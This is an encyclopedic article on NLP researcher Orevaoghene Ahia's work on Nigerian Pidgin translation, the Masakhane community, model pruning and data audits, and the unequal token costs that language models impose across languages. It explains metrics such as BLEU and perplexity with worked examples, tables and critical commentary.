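# Orevaoghene Ahia: from Nigerian Pidgin translation to fairness across languages in language models

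## Nigerian Pidgin translation and the Masakhane community, 2019 to 2021

Orevaoghene Ahia is a Nigerian computer scientist who studies natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, and especially how well it serves speakers of languages other than English. She worked as a research engineer at the AI company InstaDeep before starting a doctorate at the University of Washington, advised by Noah A. Smith and Yulia Tsvetkov. Her best-known result, from 2023, is that speakers of many languages pay more than English speakers for the same use of a commercial language model.

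TechCabal's *How two Nigerian AI engineers built the world’s first pidgin-to-English translation model* (2019) gives the fullest account of how Ahia came to the field. Ahia studied marine sciences at the University of Lagos, and Kelechi Ogueji, the co-author of her first papers, studied industrial engineering at the University of Ibadan. TechCabal reported that both taught themselves machine learning after graduating in 2018. They became colleagues at InstaDeep's Lagos office and helped run AI Saturdays Lagos, a weekly meet-up with free practical lessons in machine learning.

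### Terms and a worked example

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data to train models on, however many people speak it. In *PidginUNMT*, Ogueji and Ahia (2019) credited Nigerian Pidgin, an English-based language, with 75 million speakers in Nigeria, but it had no Wikipedia edition at the time. Translation systems normally learn from a parallel corpus, a set of the same sentences in two or more languages. An example of a sentence pair is the English "what are most people today not aware of?" and the Pidgin "wetin many people today no know?"

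Researchers usually score a translation system with BLEU, which compares the system's output with a human reference translation. The calculation takes the share of single words in the output that also occur in the reference, then the same share for runs of two, three and four words. BLEU is the geometric mean of these four shares, multiplied by a penalty if the output is too short:

BLEU = 100 × penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

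For the English question above, Ogueji and Ahia's model produced "wetin most people are today no dey aware of". Four of its nine words and one of its eight two-word sequences ("today no") appear in the reference, but none of its longer sequences do. The BLEU score for this sentence alone is therefore zero, although the translation keeps part of the meaning. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set for this reason, but it still undervalues good translations that use different words from the reference. By a common rule of thumb, translations that score below 10 are close to useless and those that score above 30 are understandable.

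Before a model can process a sentence, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units of the model's input and output. A word-level tokenizer splits at the spaces and has no entry for a word missing from the training text. Byte pair encoding (BPE) avoids this problem by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text into one piece, until it reaches a set number of pieces. A common word like "people" ends up as one token, while a rare one like "biabia" (beard) may remain split into several.

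Many newer tokenizers start from bytes instead of characters. In UTF-8, the standard way to store text, an English letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter takes two, and a Telugu code point (a numbered entry in the Unicode table of characters) takes three. These differences have little effect on Pidgin, which uses the Latin alphabet, but they matter a great deal in Ahia's later research.

### PidginUNMT

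Ogueji suggested the Pidgin project. He and a friend had wanted to generate a song from the lyrics of the Nigerian stars Davido and Wizkid, but found no Pidgin corpus to use. Ahia, who grew up with Pidgin at home, told TechCabal that it was "insane" for most new technology to serve speakers of very high-resource languages. Ahia and Ogueji built their system between June and August 2019.

Ogueji and Ahia had no parallel corpus when they began, so they scraped a Pidgin news site and cleaned the text into 56,695 sentences with 32,925 distinct words. These sentences had no English counterparts, although TechCabal called the result a catalogue of word pairs. For paired data, they took a list of 1,097 Pidgin words with English translations from an online dictionary and corrected it by hand.

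Next they gave each word an embedding, a list of 300 numbers chosen so that words from similar contexts lie close together. Pidgin shares much of its vocabulary with English, so they started from ready-made English embeddings and trained them further on the Pidgin sentences to predict each word from its neighbours. They then looked for a linear map between the two sets of embeddings that would place each word next to its translation. On 108 validation pairs, random guessing finds the right word 0.9% of the time. A map learned without the dictionary reached 3.3%. Procrustes alignment, which finds the rotation that best superimposes the known pairs, reached 8.5%, and a method that optimises retrieval directly reached 12.8%, or about 14 of the 108 words.

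Translation without sentence pairs depends on a similar idea. If a network represents Pidgin and English sentences in a common form, it can take in one language and put out the other. Ogueji and Ahia used a Transformer, the standard architecture for translation, in which an encoder turns a sentence into vectors and a decoder turns vectors back into a sentence. The two languages shared three of the four layers on each side. Each training step had three parts:

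1. A small separate network, the discriminator, practises predicting which language an encoded sentence came from.
2. The translation model reconstructs sentences in each language from noisy copies. Training also adjusts the encoder until the discriminator can no longer tell the two languages apart.
3. The model translates a real sentence into the other language, however badly, and then practises recovering the original from that rough translation. The original serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to supply a human translation.

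Training took about three days on one graphics processor. The project cost the authors about $2,000, most of it for Amazon's cloud computing. They tested the model on 2,101 sentence pairs from JW300, a parallel corpus of Jehovah's Witness publications. It scored 7.93 BLEU when translating into English and 5.18 into Pidgin. It translated "dem dey really make us strong" as "he 's really made us strong", which keeps the gist but gets the pronoun wrong.

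These scores are low, but the test was hard because the model was trained on news and tested on religious prose. However, the authors chose the best version of the model by its BLEU score on the same test set, which inflates the result somewhat. As the project's GitHub page correctly states, training used no parallel sentences, but the authors did use them to select the final model.

Ogueji and Ahia made too broad a claim when they described this as the first NLP work of any kind on the language. Bernard Caron and colleagues also published a grammatically annotated corpus of spoken Nigerian Pidgin in 2019, which Adelani, Shode and colleagues (2024) drew on in *Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?*. The narrower claim to the first Pidgin translation model has held up better.

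Press reports also overstated the venue. Ripples Nigeria's *2 Nigerian AI engineers develop world’s first pidgin-to-English translation model* reported that the work was accepted at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. TechCabal did too, though its article later mentions two workshops. The paper itself is marked as accepted at one workshop, Machine Learning for the Developing World, held alongside NeurIPS 2019. Workshops select their papers separately from the main conference.

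Neither author got to Vancouver to present the paper. TechCabal attributed this to Canadian visa delays, and reported that Canada had refused or severely delayed Ahia's visa applications twice in two years. Ogueji pointed out that many top AI conferences take place in countries with restrictive visa rules.

### The 2020 baselines

After PidginUNMT, the pair's next paper was *Towards Supervised and Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Baselines for Nigerian Pidgin* (Ahia and Ogueji, 2020). It reports different experiments, cites PidginUNMT as earlier work and reuses its scores for comparison. The paper appeared at the AfricaNLP workshop at ICLR, another machine learning conference, in April 2020. InstaDeep (2020) announced it as a contributed talk by Ahia, at an event that the pandemic had moved online. InstaDeep's *Lagos Team Builds A World-First NLP Translation Model* treats the two papers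 as one, giving the later title to the work accepted in 2019.

By then the authors could use JW300 for training as well as testing. They trained one supervised model with word-level tokens and another with 4,000 BPE tokens, both on 20,214 sentence pairs, and tested them on the same 2,101 sentences as before.

| Model | BLEU, English to Pidgin | BLEU, Pidgin to English |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised, word-level | 5.18 | 7.93 |
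| Supervised, word-level | 17.73 | 24.67 |
| Supervised, BPE | 24.29 | 13.00 |

Sentence pairs helped a great deal, but by less than the gap in the table. The supervised models were trained and tested on the same kind of religious text, while the unsupervised model was trained only on news, so part of the gap comes from the difference in subject matter.

The tokenization result is stranger, because BPE raised the score by more than six points in one direction and lowered it by more than eleven in the other. Ahia and Ogueji offered no explanation. Tokenization was not the only difference between the models, since the BPE model had six encoder and six decoder layers, the word-level model had four of each, and their embedding sizes also differed. Some of the BPE model's English output also contained stray text from the training data. One translation opened with "5, 6. (a)", apparently the numbering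 of a study question.

Ahia and Ogueji wrote that first-language speakers rated the translations "very well", but did not give the number of raters or their scores. That spring, Chang, Adelani and colleagues (2020) used unsupervised translation to produce Pidgin descriptions from structured data in *Unsupervised Pidgin Text Generation By Pivoting English Data and Self-Training*. Human evaluation showed gains in fluency and relevance, but they judged the output far from practical use.

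### Masakhane and participatory research

The JW300 test set came from Masakhane, a community that began at the 2019 Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning school. Orife, Kreutzer and colleagues (2020), in *Masakhane*, describe it as an open, online research effort on machine translation for African languages. They start from the fact that five of the 2,695 author affiliations at the main NLP conferences of 2019 were in Africa. They attribute this to a lack of funding, earlier work published in closed journals or never digitized, visas, and the cost of flights. Ahia is a co-author. The group listed names in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all"), which stands for the community.

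Masakhane made it very easy for newcomers to run a first experiment. A newcomer opened a prepared notebook in a web browser, chose a language and trained a small Transformer on a free graphics processor. The training text came from JW300, which included English and 101 African languages. The newcomer then published the data, code and score so that others could reproduce the result. The community required no academic qualifications and met online every week. By February 2020, it had 144 participants and 30 translation results covering 28 languages.

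Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues (2020) explain the reasoning behind this approach in *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation*. Translation research needs people to write texts, translate them, select them for a dataset, build models and judge the output. French and German have people who do all of this work and supply each other with what they need. For many African languages, outsiders who could not read the languages have chosen the data and built the models. Participatory research involves speakers at every stage, including choosing the research questions, whether or not they have research training. Masakhane assigned no fixed roles, so someone who joined hoping to translate school materials could end up training models. In one case, contact between a translator in South Africa's parliament and a language technologist gave the community access to parliamentary texts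 that were public in principle but hard to obtain.

The Masakhane community, by then over 400 people, published 46 translation benchmarks, most of them from English into one of 39 African languages. Eleven volunteers corrected 707 machine translations in nine languages within ten days. According to InstaDeep (2020), Ahia and Ogueji built the Pidgin and Tiv models and evaluated the Pidgin translations.

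That evaluation is the most informative test of the early Pidgin work. The Pidgin model scored 23.29 on JW300, in line with the baselines paper. The evaluators then corrected its translations of 39 sentences from a COVID-19 survey and 100 from TED talks, and the team scored the raw output against the corrected versions. The model scored 3.03 on the survey and 9.76 on the talks. Even these low scores overstate the model's quality, because a corrector keeps whatever is usable, which makes the corrected version a lenient reference. On the survey, the evaluators made almost one edit per word. Nekoto and colleagues concluded that JW300 scores overestimate quality for every language they checked except Yorùbá.

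The community's next large project was *MasakhaNER* (Adelani, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), a dataset for named entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, places and organizations in text. Native speakers labelled these names, as well as dates, in local news sentences from ten African languages, including 3,000 sentences from the BBC's Pidgin service. The best models averaged about 83 out of 100 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed names and false alarms, and reached 90 on Pidgin.

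On six languages for which the models had no labelled examples, training on a small dataset from the same continent worked better than training on a large English one. A model trained on about 1,900 Hausa sentences averaged 53 across the six languages, while one trained on about 14,000 English sentences averaged 37.

MasakhaNER has 61 authors and lists Ahia under InstaDeep, but does not specify individual tasks. The annotators, who were unpaid, are all included as authors, but so are people who did other work, so it is unclear whether Ahia annotated the Pidgin text. Ahia is also an author of the sequel, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (Adelani, Neubig and colleagues, 2022).

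Ahia continued this work after moving to Seattle, coauthoring two papers on African languages. *AfriQA* (Ogundepo, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2023) presents over 12,000 question-answering examples in ten African languages, where each answer has to come from text in another language. In *Better Quality Pre-training Data and T5 Models for African Languages*, Oladipo, Adeyemi and colleagues (2023) cleaned web text for 16 languages and trained a model more than twice as effective at cross-lingual question answering as multilingual T5, a standard Google model. An earlier audit that Ahia coauthored had shown the need for cleaner text.

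### The Pidgin work in the light of later findings

In 2019 Ogueji and Ahia treated Pidgin as "fairly uniform" across countries. Adelani and colleagues have since shown that even within Nigeria two written varieties differ considerably. The BBC has used one, West African Pidgin English, for its regional news site since 2017. The other, Naija, is the everyday Nigerian form, and volunteers write a Wikipedia edition in it. For example, "Two pesin in di car dey injured" in the BBC style becomes "Na wund di two pesin get for di moto" in Naija.

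Adelani and colleagues compared the same Wikipedia sentences in English, West African Pidgin English (the BBC style) and Naija, counting the single-character edits needed to turn the English into each variety. The average was about 22 for West African Pidgin English and 54 for Naija. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 53.8 BLEU when translating from English into West African Pidgin English and 26.7 into Naija. Including five worked examples in the prompt raised the first score by eleven points and the second by about three.

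This gap is unlikely to be an artefact of the test, because original BBC text was also much closer to English than the Naija text was. The test's design may still account for some of the gap, since the Naija sentences were original writing, while a translator had produced the BBC-style versions from English, and translations tend to stay close to their source.

Adelani and colleagues class JW300 as Naija and the BBC's text as West African Pidgin English. By that classification, the translation baselines and the Pidgin part of MasakhaNER cover different varieties under one name, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other. Adelani and colleagues also found that models trained on religious text generally did badly on other subjects, which fits the Pidgin model's sharp drop in performance on the COVID-19 survey.

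By then, Ahia and Ogueji had taken up the question of variation themselves. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (Lent, Ogueji and colleagues, 2022), Ahia helped survey speakers of creoles, languages that, like Pidgin, grew out of contact between other languages. The team found that what people want from language technology can differ sharply even between creoles that outsiders consider very similar.

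Researchers were still using PidginUNMT as a point of comparison six years later. In *How Effective Are AI Models in Translating English Scientific Texts*, Oladipupo, Soronnadi and colleagues (2025) tested it on biology texts alongside GPT-4 and three multilingual models, two of them adapted to African languages. They reported significant gaps in performance and attributed the difficulty to scarce data and unfamiliar subject matter, which Ogueji and Ahia had also faced in 2019.

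## Pruning and data quality with Julia Kreutzer and Sara Hooker, 2021 to 2024

Between 2021 and 2024, Ahia wrote three papers with Julia Kreutzer and Sara Hooker on making models smaller or cheaper to train. Speakers of low-resource languages often have little computing power as well as little data, so a model that serves them may have to run on cheap hardware. Ahia also contributed to a large audit of training data, with Kreutzer as first author.

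Ahia and Kreutzer knew each other's work from Masakhane, where both co-wrote Nekoto and colleagues' participatory research paper. Kreutzer's profile from Mila, a Quebec AI institute, lists a doctorate from Heidelberg University and a post at Google Translate in Montreal, which Kreutzer held when the collaboration began. Hooker was at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and had shown in earlier work on image recognition that a compressed network can match the original's average accuracy but behave very differently on rare examples.

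Hooker began leading Cohere For AI, the nonprofit research lab of the AI company Cohere, in 2022 (Fortune, 2025), and Kreutzer later joined the lab. Hooker has since left to co-found Adaption Labs, which raised $50 million (Kahn, *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, 2026).

### The low-resource double bind

In *The Low-Resource Double Bind*, Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker (2021) coined the title phrase to describe how scarce data and scarce computing power tend to occur together. They matched 22 languages to the countries with the most speakers and looked up what share of monthly income a gigabyte of mobile data cost there. Languages with less text and labelled data tended to be spoken in countries where mobile data was less affordable. The price of mobile data is only a rough proxy for access to computing.

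Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing some of its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The share removed is the network's sparsity. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they matter least. For example, pruning the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 to 50% sparsity sets −0.05 and 0.3 to zero. Ahia and colleagues pruned gradually during training so that the remaining weights could adjust. In a 100,000-step run, for example, they pruned every 2,000 steps between step 2,000 and step 80,000. At 90% sparsity, 4.6 million of 46.1 million weights were left. The zeros save memory and, with suitable software or hardware, time.

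They trained separate models to translate from English into Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and German, using JW300, the Jehovah's Witness corpus used for the Pidgin baselines. The training sets ranged from 212,000 sentence pairs for Hausa to 1.9 million for German. To separate the effect of the language from that of the amount of data, they also trained every model on 200,000 pairs. They compared the dense (unpruned) models with versions pruned to seven levels of sparsity, from 50% to 98%.

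One test set contained sentences that are frequent across JW300's African languages. The other was a random sample, with many more rare words and phrases. These are the BLEU scores of the models trained on 200,000 pairs:

| Language | Frequent: dense | 90% sparse | 98% sparse | Random: dense | 90% sparse | 98% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 39.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 28.5 | 27.4 | 18.3 |
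| Igbo | 40.3 | 36.9 | 30.3 | 36.7 | 35.9 | 26.0 |
| Hausa | 37.5 | 36.0 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 | 25.0 |
| German | 36.1 | 35.0 | 25.6 | 23.8 | 23.1 | 13.8 |

The appendix gives Hausa's 90% score on frequent sentences as 32.05 in one place and 35.98 in another. The second fits the neighbouring results better. The appendix also repeats almost all the frequent-sentence scores, to two decimals, for the models trained on the full data, which is very unlikely to be correct.

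Up to 80% sparsity, every model kept at least 95% of its BLEU score. Ahia and colleagues concluded that pruning beyond this level hurts rare sentences disproportionately, but in the table this is true only at extreme sparsity. At 98%, German lost 42% of its score on the random sample and 29% on frequent sentences, and the other three languages show the same pattern. At 90%, all four languages lost a slightly smaller share on the random sample than on frequent sentences. The results also don't show that pruning hurts low-resource languages most, because German lost the largest share of its score at 98% when all four languages had equal data.

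Human ratings of the translations barely changed at 90% sparsity. On a six-point scale, the average rating for frequent sentences fell from 4.17 to 4.06 for German, stayed at 3.66 for Yoruba, and rose slightly for Igbo and Hausa. Ratings on the random sample changed just as little. Each translation into an African language received only one rating, so differences this small mean little, but the ratings would have shown a serious loss of quality.

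Every model did worse on text outside JW300, including software documentation, Wikipedia sentences and translations of the Quran. More surprisingly, with 200,000 training pairs, the 90% sparse models outscored the dense ones on this text in all four languages. The advantage disappeared when the German models were trained on all 1.9 million pairs.

Ahia and colleagues attribute this to memorization. On the least typical German sentences in the training data, the dense model scored 62 BLEU and the 90% sparse model 25. On the least typical sentences in the random test set, which neither model was trained on, the sparse model scored slightly higher, 23.1 to 22.4. The dense model had used its extra capacity to memorize peculiarities of a narrow religious corpus that were useless elsewhere. This matters for languages whose only large corpus is religious, as the Pidgin model's failure on a COVID-19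 survey had already shown.

The authors say they studied only limits on computing at deployment. They trained on Google's specialised processors and assumed no limits on computing during training, so the method helps people who receive a finished model more than teams that must train their own. They also built each model from scratch for one language, and suggested large pretrained multilingual models as a next step.

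### One model for 40 languages

Ogueji, Ahia and colleagues (2022) took that step in *Intriguing Properties of Compression on Multilingual Models*. They started with mBERT, a Google model pretrained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, and trained it further in 40 of those languages for named entity recognition, the task in MasakhaNER. Javanese, Burmese and Yoruba had only 100 training sentences each, while the languages with the most data had 20,000. They pruned the model to between 50% and 98% sparsity during this training and averaged the results of three runs.

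At 50% to 70% sparsity, 26 of the 40 languages scored slightly higher than with the dense model, including all three that had 100 sentences. At higher sparsity the pattern reversed, and the languages with the least training data lost the most. *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?* (2022), a concurrent study, also found that some language pairs improved after compression.

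The team then replaced names in the test sentences with other names of the same type. The dense model's score fell almost to zero, apparently because it had memorized particular names, while the pruned models came close to their original scores. This advantage disappeared when the team also pruned the embeddings.

Both studies found that moderate pruning does little harm, that extreme pruning harms performance on whatever is rare in the training data, and that a smaller model can perform better on unfamiliar input. Their results conflict on embeddings, which Ahia and colleagues had pruned in 2021 without losing the benefit on unfamiliar text. This is possibly because the 2021 models learned their embeddings while being pruned, whereas mBERT's came from a much larger body of text, but neither study tested this. The 2022 results rest on a single model and on software-assigned labels with known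 errors.

### Tests on newer models

Both studies kept training their models during pruning. With today's much larger language models, developers often compress a finished model without further training, and the results are then far less even across languages. In *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026), removing half the weights of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, in a single pass lowered accuracy on open questions by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. In the earlier work, 50% sparsity had been harmless. Further training still seems to help. *AfriNLLB* (2026) describes translation models for African languages that run 20% to 50% faster after whole layers are removed and the models are retrained, with little loss of quality.

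Quantization, now a more common form of compression than pruning, keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. In *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation*, Marie and Fujita (2025) tested five models on 55 languages. Storing weights in 4 bits often did little damage, especially in large models. At 2 bits, Qwen3-8B lost about 2 points on COMET, an automatic quality score, when translating from English into Japanese or French, and about 17 when translating into Bengali or Malayalam. COMET scores are not strictly comparable between languages, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to the metric.

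Scarce data may not be the main reason compression hurts some languages more than others. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (2026) quantized Qwen2.5-3B to 3 bits and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. Perplexity rose 1.35-fold for English, 3.49-fold for Korean and 4.37-fold for Arabic, though neither Korean nor Arabic is short of digital text. It rose only slightly more for French and Spanish than for English. *UniComp* (2026) also found that compression hurt other languages more than English, but it found no consistent extra loss for low-resource languages.

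One possible cause is calibration, in which developers run sample text, usually English, through a model to decide which weights matter. Changing the sample does not reliably fix the problem. In *Calibration Language Shapes Block-Influence Pruning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a balanced mix of languages improved results for Hindi and Marathi in one Llama model but made them much worse for Tamil.

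The damage is not always uneven across languages, either. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compared English with other languages in 40 combinations of task and compressed model. The other languages did significantly worse in nine, eight of which involved a single task whose design made it partly easier in English.

### Auditing web text

A small model still needs good data, and developers had begun automatically collecting web text in hundreds of languages. In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) checked what these collections contained. The paper appeared in a journal in 2022, and its 52 authors include Ahia and many others from Masakhane.

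The team recruited 51 volunteers who together had a good command of about 70 languages. For each of 205 corpora, a volunteer read up to 100 randomly chosen lines and labelled each one as correct, a wrong translation, text in the wrong language, or not language. Extra labels marked correct lines that were very short phrases or boilerplate, and volunteers also flagged offensive or pornographic text. For languages that nobody on the team spoke, volunteers relied on dictionaries and web searches. The instructions were lenient, so a translation with mistakes counted as correct if it conveyed the overall meaning.

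Fifteen of the 205 corpora had no correct lines in the sample, and 87 had fewer than half their lines correct. Of the five collections, CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix consist of sentence pairs, while OSCAR and mC4 consist of text in single languages.

| Collection | Languages audited | Correct lines, each language counted equally | Correct lines, weighted by corpus size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% |
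| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% |

Few people had noticed the problems because, as the last column shows, a random line from mC4 will probably be in one of eight large languages, whose text is of nearly perfect quality. African languages were among the worst affected, and much of mC4's "Shona" is really Kinyarwanda. WikiMatrix often paired sentences that looked alike but stated different facts, such as an English sentence naming Boris Johnson as Britain's prime minister and a Dutch one naming Mark Rutte as the Netherlands'.

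These percentages are rough estimates. The team deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the results do not describe the collections as a whole, and volunteers who did not know the language sometimes misjudged lines. On a sample from CCAligned, these volunteers' judgments of whether a line was correct matched those of proficient speakers 79% of the time.

Automatically filtering the worst CCAligned corpora with a language identifier raised the median share of text in the right languages from 14% to 44%, but discarded over three quarters of the good sentences. In JW300, 48 of the 417 language labels were for sign languages, but the text under them was mostly English or Spanish.

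### Choosing which sentences to keep

Chimoto, Gala and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Learning Periods*, looked for a cheaper way to pick out useful training data. Ahia, Kreutzer and Hooker are all co-authors. "Pruning" here means discarding training sentences instead of weights. The method, Checkpoints Across Time (CAT), relies on how quickly a translation model learns each sentence early in training. It uses the perplexity of a translation with T words:

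perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log P(word))

If the model gives each word in a sentence a probability of 1 in 50, the sentence's perplexity is 50. The best version of CAT trains the model on all the data for five epochs (complete passes), then scores each sentence by how much its perplexity fell between the end of the first epoch and the end of the fifth. A drop from 50 to 10 scores 40. CAT keeps the highest-scoring sentences and continues training on only those.

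With 3.8 million sentence pairs per language, the German model kept 99% of its BLEU score after losing half its data, and the French model at least 92%. The team then took the full collections, with 38 million pairs for German and French and about 23 million for Swahili, and discarded 90%. For comparison, they also selected data at random and with LaBSE, a model that judges whether two sentences in different languages mean the same. These are the BLEU scores on news text:

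| English into | All data | Random 10% | LaBSE 10% | CAT 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 42.6 | 38.8 | 9.2 | 40.3 |
| French | 35.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 34.7 |
| Swahili | 27.5 | 24.5 | 28.9 | 15.3 |

CAT beat random selection by only about 1.5 points in German and French, and did far worse than random selection in Swahili. It had beaten random selection in Swahili on the smaller dataset, so the authors' remark that the full-scale results were similar does not hold for that language. A model trained on the tenth of the Swahili data that LaBSE selected did better than one trained on all of it, but the German model trained on LaBSE's selection performed very poorly.

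Chimoto and colleagues attribute the contrast to data quality, because software had matched the Swahili pairs from web pages. That fits the audit's findings. CAT measures whether a model is learning a sentence but does not directly check whether the translation is right, which LaBSE estimates.

Training time also falls by less than 90%. Training on a tenth of the 3.8 million pairs took about one hour instead of four and a half, but CAT first requires five epochs on the full dataset, which is at least a sixth of a full run. Comparing the first two epochs instead takes less compute but usually gives slightly worse results. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) proposes detecting when the critical early phase of training ends and discarding data only after that.

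## Doctoral work in Seattle and the price of a token, 2023

Ahia began her doctorate at the University of Washington between 2021 and May 2023. *MasakhaNER* still listed her under InstaDeep in 2021, and the first version of *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) listed her under the university in May 2023.

Her advisers run separate research groups. Smith's group, Noah's ARK, has listed Ahia as a doctoral student alongside Hila Gonen, Sachin Kumar and Jungo Kasai, all co-authors of the 2023 paper. Tsvetkov's group works on large language models, AI ethics and multilingual NLP, and aims to extend language technology "beyond narrow populations", according to Schmidt Sciences' *Yulia Tsvetkov*. The paper's acknowledgements include Tsvetkov's Sloan fellowship and CAREER award from the US National Science Foundation, and Kumar's Google PhD fellowship.

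Ahia also worked on interpretability, the study of why a model makes its predictions. In *LEXplain* (Ahia, Gonen and colleagues, 2023), she and both advisers used lists of task-related words to train models to explain their predictions better. In toxicity detection, the method also made models rely less on a spurious association with African American English. For *That was the last straw, we need more* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023), Ahia and her co-authors tested translation on 512 pairs of English sentences containing idioms. Dedicated translation models kept translating the idioms literally even when the context called for a figurative reading, while language models used context much better.

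### Four questions about commercial language models

Companies sell access to language models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its reply. Most charge a fixed rate per token for both. Ahia and colleagues asked four questions about this arrangement:

1. Do all languages need the same number of tokens to convey the same information?
2. If not, how much more do speakers of some languages pay?
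3. Does a higher token count also make the model less useful?
4. Are the people who pay more also the ones who can least afford it?

They studied ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), OpenAI's commercial product, and BLOOMZ, an open model trained on 46 languages. They measured cost and performance in 22 languages on five benchmarks, using at most 500 randomly chosen test items for each task. The three benchmarks that matter most below are XLSUM, in which the model summarizes a news article in the article's own language; CrossSum, in which it writes the summary in English; and XFACT, in which it judges whether a real-world claim is true.

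### Token counts

For the first question, the team ran ChatGPT's tokenizer on FLORES-200, a parallel corpus in over 200 languages, and computed the average number of tokens per sentence. Many earlier studies had counted tokens per word, but Ahia and colleagues used sentences because customers pay for the whole text and because many of the languages had no software for splitting text into words.

Languages in the Latin script needed the fewest tokens. Japanese and the languages written in Cyrillic came fairly close, but languages with a script of their own, such as Telugu, needed up to five times as many. Even if OpenAI built the tokenizer mostly from English text, the amount of text in each language could not fully explain these differences, because low-resource languages in the Latin script often needed fewer tokens than better-resourced languages in other scripts. OpenAI had not published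 its training data, so the team used CC100, a large public web corpus, to estimate how much text each language had.

To separate the two factors, Ahia and colleagues trained new tokenizers on parallel text, so that every language contributed the same content, with one language for each script. They varied the size of the vocabulary, the set of pieces a tokenizer can use, up to 50,000 entries, and then tokenized the training text itself. A gap between scripts remained at every size, and when the vocabulary was small, most scripts needed far more tokens than Latin or Hangul, the Korean script. The team concluded that properties of the language or its script also matter, including how Unicode represents it. Because each script had only one language, the experiment cannot show whether the language or the script was responsible.

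In *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues (2023) studied the same problem at the same time and found differences of up to 15-fold. Tom's Hardware, in *AI Fees Up to 15x Cheaper for English Than Other Languages*, reported that the largest difference was for Shan, a language of Myanmar. Petrov and colleagues also examined processing time and the amount of text a model can accept. Ahia and colleagues examined the consequences further by testing how well the models performed and comparing the results with living standards.

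### What the gap does to a bill

The cost of a job is simple to calculate:

cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Suppose a news agency wants summaries of 100,000 articles, and in English each article takes 1,000 tokens and each summary 100. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) lists GPT-3.5 prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the agency would pay $50 for the 100 million input tokens and $15 for the 10 million output tokens, or $65 in total. In a language that needs five times as many tokens, the same job would cost $325.

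In their XLSUM experiments, Ahia and colleagues paid up to four times as much for Telugu and Amharic as for English. This figure is less exact than the FLORES-200 counts because XLSUM's articles are not translations of each other, so differences in article length also affect the cost. Every prompt's instructions were in English, which slightly narrows the gap.

### Room for examples

A language model often does a task better when the prompt includes a few examples, such as articles paired with good summaries. ChatGPT could handle at most 4,096 tokens at a time, including its own answer. If an article and its summary take 600 tokens in English, six pairs fit, which allows five examples plus the article to be summarized. In a language that needs five times as many tokens, each pair takes 3,000, and there is no room for even one example.

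This happened with most of the Telugu articles in XLSUM. Where examples did fit, ChatGPT's scores rose in most languages on every task as the team added more. The team could test some languages, including Telugu and Thai, only without examples, but suspected from the trend elsewhere that these languages would have benefited too. That is a reasonable guess, but they treat an inferred loss as a measured one when they conclude that ChatGPT's usefulness is "much lower" for these speakers.

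BLOOMZ did not benefit from examples. Its performance sometimes fell with a single example, and it tended to copy phrases from the example into its answer. Even so, BLOOMZ without examples beat ChatGPT with examples in most cases. The harm from losing examples therefore depends on the model.

The free service through which the team used BLOOMZ accepted only 1,000 tokens, so they had to cut some articles short, and the summaries of those articles were worse. But the truncated articles also had the most tokens, so they may have been harder to summarize anyway.

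### "Double unfairness"

Ahia and colleagues then compared their results with the Human Development Index (HDI), a United Nations measure that combines life expectancy, education and income. They gave each language the HDI of the country where it has the most speakers. Across the languages they plotted, the correlation between HDI and token count was close to −0.5, so languages of countries with a lower HDI tended to need more tokens.

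They claimed that people in less developed countries pay more and often get worse results, which they called "double unfairness". If this is right, cost should correlate negatively with HDI, performance should correlate positively with HDI, and performance should correlate negatively with cost. The table shows the published correlations. Spearman correlations compare rankings, while Pearson correlations measure how closely the values follow a straight line.

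| Correlation between | Measure | XFACT | XLSUM | CrossSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and HDI | Spearman | −0.41 | −0.42 | −0.41 |
| Cost and HDI | Pearson | −0.60 | −0.43 | −0.45 |
| HDI and performance | Spearman | 0.34 | −0.44 | −0.18 |
| HDI and performance | Pearson | 0.38 | −0.57 | 0.24 |
| Cost and performance | Spearman | −0.61 | −0.23 | 0.27 |
| Cost and performance | Pearson | −0.55 | 0.21 | −0.17 |

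The first half of the claim holds for all three tasks, but the second half holds only for XFACT. On XLSUM, performance was better in languages of less developed countries, and on CrossSum the sign depends on which correlation one uses. A negative correlation between HDI and performance is evidence against the claim, though the authors wrote that the "mostly" negative correlations supported it.

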